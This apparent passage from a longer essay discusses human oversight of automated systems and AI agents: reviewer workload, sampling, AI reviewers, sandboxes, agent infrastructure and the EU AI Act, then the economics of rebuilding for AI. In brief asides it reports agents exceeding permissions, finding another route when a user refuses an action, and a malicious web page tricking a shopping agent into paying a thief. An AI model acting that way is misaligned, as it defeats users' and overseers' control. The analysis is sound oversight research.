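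Rebuilding for machines often leaves people less time to intervene. Stock markets needed automatic circuit breakers for this reason. An agent using declared tools created a week's fitness plan in 14 seconds, which left a user far less time to notice a mistake than the 21 minutes another agent took on ordinary pages.

The lost minutes hardly matter for a wrong fitness plan, which is easy to correct, but they would matter much more for a payment that nobody can reverse. Designers can therefore keep most of the speed by delaying only the steps that are hard to undo.

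Bainbridge saw no way for a person to check a faster computer's decisions in real time. If someone has to follow every decision, the computer must work at that person's pace and use methods the person understands, even if other methods are more efficient. A company may be reluctant to slow its machines down if its rivals don't.

### Seeing what happens

People who control a process by hand often notice abnormal readings because they need those readings to do the work. Staff who move from the factory floor to a control room see only what somebody decided to measure or film. They may have more data than before but still miss an odd noise that no sensor records.

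Operators also have to monitor the automated system. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

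Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller might run a worn pump harder and harder, so that the pump's output looks normal until it can't go any faster. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously.

People overseeing AI agents may see an action without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval request that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

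### Understanding it

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people with low "situation awareness" (a poor grasp of what was going on) took longer to decide what to do. They had most likely lost awareness because they were passively receiving answers instead of working through the problem. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. In a later experiment with 30 people, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

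In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a bug that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a bug that the tests missed in the last two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

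Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden bugs. Most of them did check the code, but their checks often couldn't have exposed the bug:

| What participants did | Tasks with a hidden bug |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a usable result | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the bug | 35 |
| Recognised the bug | 30 |
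| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two bugs without this kind of targeted check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a hidden bug, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden bugs and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't.

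This is good evidence that a confident approval doesn't mean much by itself. It is weaker evidence about how often professionals miss bugs, because the tasks were short and some participants said they hadn't tried as hard as they would on important work. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on oversight relies on artificial tasks like these.

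Supervising an agent can also improve a person's judgement. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used websites designed to manipulate them, completing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), research of this kind has found that overseeing an agent helps people avoid manipulation but narrows their attention and adds to their mental load. People may be better at spotting tricks when they aren't doing the task themselves.

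### Keeping skills in practice

An operator usually has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal work. But if the automation is reliable, the operator has had less practice than someone who does the job every day. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that later operators would not have that chance. At one plant, the night shift switched the process to manual control when no managers were present. She took this as a sign that skill matters a lot to workers, since watching a machine is boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

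Bainbridge's main remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If that wasn't possible, they could practise on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She was writing about early 1980s technology, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found the same problems persisted.

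Rebuilding can remove the opportunity to practise old skills, as when a container yard has no room for people. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who supervise agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. It also suggests rotating them between tasks and sharing long periods of supervision among several people. These measures seem sensible, but a company would have to pay people to do work that a machine could do more cheaply.

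### The power to stop it

Some machines are easy to stop, but others, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep running while somebody deals with the fault. Rebuilding can make stopping expensive even when it is technically simple, because going back to manual work costs more, as in the converted packing building.

An overseer also needs authority that others respect. Tribunals' rulings against Robodebt, for example, didn't stop the scheme.

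Users of AI agents often give up the chance to object before an agent acts. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users chose this to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired or under pressure to finish, and may trust the agent no more than before. It also points out that refusing one action may not stop the task, because agents look for another way to do it.

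### One change in six

Suppose AI agents make 30 changes an hour to a company's software, and a careful review of each takes 12 minutes. One reviewer can review five changes an hour, or one in six. Reviewing every change would take six people doing nothing else.

Twelve minutes is a reasonable amount of time. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who dealt successfully with a hidden bug spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, including the time the agent took to write the code, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Each task involved only one function.

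If the agents' output doubles to 60 changes an hour, the reviewer can review only one in 12. Better documentation could make up for this if it cut the time for a careful review to six minutes. But at the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half.

A reviewer with an hour to check 30 changes has two minutes for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers start to approve changes by reflex and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge them. This can go unnoticed for a long time, until there is a serious failure.

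### Sampling, automatic checks and AI reviewers

If the reviewer reads one change in six at random, the sample shows fairly well how often the agents make common mistakes. In an eight-hour day, the agents make 240 changes and the reviewer reads 40. If one change in ten has a particular fault, the reviewer will see about four examples on the first day.

Sampling is much worse at stopping rare mistakes. If one change in 1,000 is disastrous, the agents will make six such changes in 25 working days. The reviewer will read one of them on average, and may not recognise that it is disastrous.

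Automatic checks can cover every change as fast as the agents make it. They can replace a person wherever somebody can state the rule exactly, such as a maximum payment, but they can't show whether the rule is good or whether the customer wanted something else. Passing a check can also make people less careful. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that when the supplied tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

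An AI reviewer could read all 30 changes and choose five for the human reviewer. Suppose those five contain 60% of the faults, and the person spends 12 minutes on each and catches 70% of the faults in them. That would catch 42% of all faults. If the person instead spent the same hour checking all 30 changes for two minutes each, and caught 20% of the faults, that would be less than half as many. These figures are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same general point that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, because each request tires the reviewer.

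In this example, 40% of the faults are in changes that no person reads. The company won't learn about them unless someone sometimes checks what the AI reviewer let through. The human reviewer could use one of the five reviews each hour to check a random change from the other 25. This takes some attention, but it addresses Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm has stopped working.

AI reviewers make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their permissions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between approving actions themselves and relying on an AI reviewer, which they may have little or no control over. An AI reviewer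 can replace much of the reading, but a person still has to decide what it should look for and how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Green's objection to required human review

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms often don't work. People tend to accept bad recommendations and sometimes reject good ones. Green thought the rules could also do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision may get the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

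Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it was suitable for the decision and that people could actually oversee it. This seems right for places rebuilt for machines, where one reviewer may be responsible for many more decisions than before. But his argument doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be better. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the 71 hidden bugs, but they caught some that would otherwise have remained.

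An employer could test its reviewers by planting faults and counting how many they caught. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

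### Identities, records and ways to undo mistakes

Rebuilding can also make machines much easier to oversee, for example by letting a website distinguish an agent from its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents for identifying them, controlling how they interact with others and correcting the harm they do. It compares these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining the drivers.

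Suppose a malicious web page tricks a shopping agent into sending money to a thief. Several parts of the proposal could help:

- An agent ID would show which agent sent the money and could link it to any other agents it had created to do part of the work.
- A link to a legal identity would let an authorised investigator find the person or company responsible without making the name public.
- An oversight layer, which monitors the agent and lets someone intervene, could hold the payment until the user approved it.
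- A rollback system could reverse the payment afterwards.
- If the same trick was spreading between agents, the shop could close its separate channel for agents while people went on shopping.

Rebuilding infrastructure to suit AI gives overseers more to see, more time to act and more ways to stop an agent. A purpose-built interface also has fewer places to hide malicious instructions than a web page, though it can't exclude them completely. Lù and colleagues add that a website could offer agents fewer actions than it offers people.

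Chan and colleagues think it may be urgent to encourage separate channels for agents, because agents could soon use ordinary web pages well enough not to need them. A capable agent might be harder to supervise in an environment built for people than in one built for machines. This possibility is a serious objection to the idea that rebuilding for machines generally weakens oversight.

The proposal has limits, many of which Chan and colleagues discuss. Agent IDs are useful only if other organisations recognise them. Tying agents to people's identities could endanger whistleblowers. Nobody can undo a physical injury, and people may supervise an agent less carefully if they think they can undo its mistakes. Certificates can also mislead. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified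 ones.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for agents as increasingly important but less mature at detecting and remedying harm. This weakness is significant because a complete record of what an agent did doesn't ensure that anyone will read it or correct the damage.

### An envelope as a safeguard

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, takes the idea of an envelope, which Floridi used to explain why machines succeed, and uses it to decide which machines people should accept. He argues that people can use a machine without understanding how it reaches decisions if they know enough to confine it safely. They need to know its training data, possible inputs and outputs, purpose, and operating boundaries.

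The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a simple example. Nobody can fully explain its choices, but it can only make legal moves in a board game. Robbins also accepts a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses one, the caller is no worse off than without it, and if it raises a false alarm, an ambulance is sent unnecessarily. He is much more worried about a robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first, because it could face too many situations for anyone to predict its mistakes.

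The safeguard works mainly by limiting what a machine can do, so it requires much less of the overseer. Nobody has to review AlphaGo's moves in time to prevent an injury. A well-designed envelope can therefore make up for an overseer's lack of time or understanding.

Robbins's standard may be too strict. He concluded that driverless cars were unacceptable because they would need an impractically large envelope, but Waymo's cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. A record like that is a good reason to accept a machine even if nobody can list everything it might encounter.

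General-purpose AI agents are also hard to envelop. Robbins wrote that his approach would exclude general AI, which he didn't expect soon. An agent that can read any document and use many tools has no fixed list of inputs, but its owner can still limit its outputs. Some coding agents work in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which an agent acts freely inside the sandbox and asks permission only when it needs to go outside.

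*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works in a similar way. Its agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before submitting a computing job or changing files elsewhere in the user's home folder, because some of those files control the agents' own permissions. The system also has a fully automatic mode, but the developers have not yet allowed any type of action in it.

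This should greatly reduce the number of requests, so users can consider each one more carefully. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting useful work from a folder it is allowed to edit. Robbins also accepts that an envelope doesn't make a machine effective or its purpose ethical, and that the envelope may itself harm people, for example by closing a road to pedestrians.

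### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults and interpret its results correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, stop the system safely, and remain aware that people tend to trust automated results too much.

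Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. With some exceptions, two such people must separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

These rules deal fairly directly with what overseers can see and understand and with their power to stop a system, but they are less specific about time and practice. Oversight has to suit the risks, so a regulator could object if one person had to review 30 difficult decisions an hour. But Article 14 sets no maximum workload, and a training course doesn't give overseers the same practice as regularly doing the work.

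The Act also covers only some of the machines that people are rebuilding infrastructure for. Under the Act, an ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk, and a program like Robodebt's, which applied a simple formula written by people, might not count as AI.

The rules for uses such as hiring and public benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law that took effect that July postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Organisations therefore have more than a year to rebuild before Article 14 applies. If they don't plan for oversight during that time, it may be expensive to add later, especially if they have already got rid of the manual alternative and the people who knew how to use it.

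## Whether rebuilding for AI differs from earlier rebuilding

After factories switched to electric motors and cities remade their streets for cars, most people still had work, and people still ran the machines. Economists and historians disagree about whether the same will be true of AI. They mostly argue about jobs and growth and rarely discuss the rebuilding itself, so it helps to compare their claims with actual cases.

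### Lee's case for continuity

In *Goldman Sachs Global Institute co-head*, a column for Fortune, George Lee (2026) describes rebuilding for AI as the latest in a long series of similar changes. Ancient Greek roads had ruts that guided carts over steep or slippery ground. Railways changed land values and divided neighbourhoods, and cars led to highways and suburbs. More recently, workers cut openings in the wall of a Walmart store so employees could load delivery drones from the sales floor.

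Lee expects places built for machines to exist alongside places built for people for some time. He hopes that once machines do more of the work in factories, kitchens and warehouses, people will build other places purely for beauty, play, learning and community. His most concrete example is parking, which takes up about 22% of the land in cities of more than a million people. A self-driving car can drop off its passenger and leave, so a city might need fewer parking spaces. Roads could also be narrower, leaving more room for pavements.

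This is possible, but a city could also give the land to traffic, especially if empty cars made traffic heavier. American motorists won the streets through a political campaign in the 1920s, and pedestrians would probably have to win an argument to get some of that space back.

Lee warns that "human spaces become incidental" if things go badly, and doesn't explain why his more hopeful outcome is more likely. He also thinks people may no longer be the main users of some rebuilt places, which weakens his comparison with highways, since people drove the cars. Goldman Sachs is an investment bank that could profit from financing the construction, although Lee was giving his own views. His connection to the bank is a reason to be wary of his optimism, but not of his historical examples.

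In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues for continuity in more detail. She points out that a successful technology can become so cheap that it makes up only a small part of the economy. In the 15th century, scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year across Europe. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year, yet printing is now only 0.5% of the British economy. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while human relationships and hand-made goods become relatively more valuable.

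Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, is also unworried about jobs. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), he answered "basically: No" when asked whether this time would be different. He thinks ageing populations will leave countries short of workers, and that people will keep inventing jobs nobody can now imagine. But he said it would be rash to predict how AI will change the world, so he seems more confident about the shortage of workers than about the effects of AI.

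New kinds of work have mattered in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940, though this doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, also studied the spread of computers from 1978 to 1998. In industries more exposed to automation, established firms fell behind early. Newer firms may have made up some of the lost employment later, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

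### The case for a break

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technologies either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic. A calculator does a sum, but someone still has to decide which sum to do. AI may be able to do both. If it can replace human thought across nearly all mental work, people who lose a job to it will have far fewer other jobs to move into.

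They think this would affect more than employment. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide education and extend political rights. Even with the printing press, one of Coyle's examples of continuity, people still wrote and read the books. If AI replaced people in all these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to give people what they want.

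Coyle argues that economic value comes from meeting human needs, however capable the technology is. But a company usually responds to a need only if someone can pay. Her argument is therefore much stronger if people keep their incomes, through work or otherwise, than if most of the money goes to whoever owns the AI.

In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what is scarce. In farming societies, land limited production. In the industrial age, owners could build more machines but still needed workers, so labour limited production. If AI and robots can do the work, owners can add labour by making more of them. Korinek thinks people might keep some roles in sport, art, religion, personal relationships and AI oversight. Coyle also expects human relationships to matter more, but Korinek worries that most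 of the income would go to owners of capital. He is affiliated with the Anthropic Institute and the University of Virginia.

Past experience is also less reassuring if AI breaks the pattern. Korinek warns in *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (Darden School of Business, 2025) that economists' experience may make it harder for them to notice when the rules suddenly change. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze complains that people tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings. He was writing about the race to build AI and its financing, but his complaint could also apply to comparing AI with printing and electric light rather than with a less comforting example, such as the California tomato harvester.

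In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Paul Krugman (2026) considers AI entirely new but still expects to learn from earlier technologies. He recommends studying several episodes instead of relying mainly on electrification. One of these is the productivity boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories include Krugman, the economist Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). But the statement concerns what might happen, so someone could sign it without expecting a break with the past. In a Wall Street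 Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

### Machines without operators

One proposed difference is that earlier machines needed operators, so the rebuilt setting kept a place for people. Workers stood at the lathes in electric factories, and people drove the cars on rebuilt streets. People are normally kept out of an automated container yard or the marked floor where Amazon's Hercules robots drive, so rebuilding in those areas differs in kind from earlier rebuilding.

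But people were building infrastructure that needed fewer workers before AI. Electric street lamps didn't need an operator at each lamp, and they took work from the children who had lit gas lamps by hand. Fanuc's fully automated line is also older than today's language models. Earlier rebuilding also left some people out, including pedestrians and tomato pickers.

Across whole businesses, the difference is still one of degree. Amazon's warehouses and Xiaomi's phone factory still need workers. One Waymo remote assistant can help dozens of cars, whereas an ordinary taxi needs a driver for every trip. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require the number of workers to reach zero, because workers could lose bargaining power well before then.

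### Many kinds of work at once

*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that the agricultural and industrial revolutions began in particular sectors and regions, while AI is spreading through almost all industries at once. Language models fit this description well because the same model can write software, shop online and screen job applications, whereas a tomato harvester is built for one crop.

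The other cases fit less well, because Amazon's robotic arms, London's trading algorithms and Denmark's benefit payments use different technologies, and each needed its own kind of rebuilding. Electric motors also spread to many industries, though over several decades, so the range of work that AI affects differs from theirs only in degree.

Rebuilding for AI would differ in kind from earlier rebuilding if AI could also do most new jobs as soon as they appeared. A tomato picker who lost work to a harvester could look for a job that no harvester could do, but new jobs would then be much less help to workers displaced by AI. None of the cases tests this, because they all concern existing work.

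Esposito and Zhang looked for early effects of language models in American data up to the first quarter of 2026. They found no clear relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and job changes at either new or established firms. Their model predicts this result at the present stage of adoption, but we would also see it if AI had no effect on employment, so the data don't settle whether people will get the new jobs.

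### Rebuilding in months

Software can change much faster than buildings. Shopify added agent tools to many merchants' shops at once, whereas factories took about four decades to get from the first electric motors to a separate motor for each machine.

Some earlier rebuilding was also fast: California's tomato growers switched to mechanical harvesters within a few years. And some software is slow to rebuild, because older code and laws can get in the way.

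Lee accepts that new physical structures are often slow and expensive to build. Cowen told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that adding more intelligence to an economy makes its other constraints more binding. A warehouse owner with better robots, for example, might still have to wait for planning permission or construction workers.

The difference in speed is one of degree, but it could still affect jobs greatly. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years, because firms have time to expand and introduce new products. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why comparing AI with electricity could be misleading even if both eventually created plenty of work.

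Fast changes also give people less time to object. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared technology to an open door that people can choose to walk through or not. Shopify made that choice for its merchants, at least at first. But a shop that has kept its ordinary pages could remove its agent tools much more easily than a port could bring drivers back into its container yard.

### AI that designs its own surroundings

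Earlier machines helped people design better ones. Mokyr describes how scientists developed thermodynamics partly by studying steam engines, and how Rudolf Diesel used that knowledge to build a new engine. People did all of that design work, whereas OpenAI's Codex wrote instructions and automatic checks for its own later runs.

This is a difference in kind, but there is little evidence that it has had much effect. In tests, instruction files written by AI didn't make agents more successful. The physical cases provide even less evidence, because people designed Amazon's warehouses, Michigan's automated lane and the parts that robots assemble.

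Korinek expects sufficiently advanced AI models to train better successors, which could accelerate progress. That would improve the machines, but not necessarily the infrastructure around them. A better model might also plan a factory better, but someone would still have to pay for the factory and build it.

### AI that can use places made for people

The last proposed difference is that AI can learn to use surroundings built for people, which would reduce the need to rebuild. Floridi credited the progress of driverless vehicles to more suitable surroundings, but Waymo's cars have since learned to use ordinary streets. Amazon's Proteus robot doesn't need markers on the floor, and ChatGPT can fill in forms on ordinary web pages. Xiaomi's humanoid robots may eventually be able to use workstations designed for people.

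Lee expects rebuilding to continue because specialised machines are more efficient. He thinks robots with purpose-built shapes will probably outnumber humanoids, and cites former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick's example of a machine that makes 1,000 pancakes an hour. Kalanick has a commercial interest, since his company is converting kitchens for robots. However, specialisation also helps online, where agents can use ordinary pages but were much faster with declared tools.

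Earlier machines could sometimes use old settings too, so AI differs from them in degree. Early electric motors turned shafts designed for steam engines, and cars were useful on country roads before anyone built highways. People could start using both without paying to rebuild everything around them. They did the rebuilding later, when they wanted more from the machines.

Waymo's cars may be at a similar stage. If cities where robotaxis succeed start building the narrower roads that Lee expects, the cars' ability to use ordinary streets will have only delayed the rebuilding. If those cities leave their roads alone for decades, that will be much better evidence that capable AI needs less rebuilding than earlier machines did.
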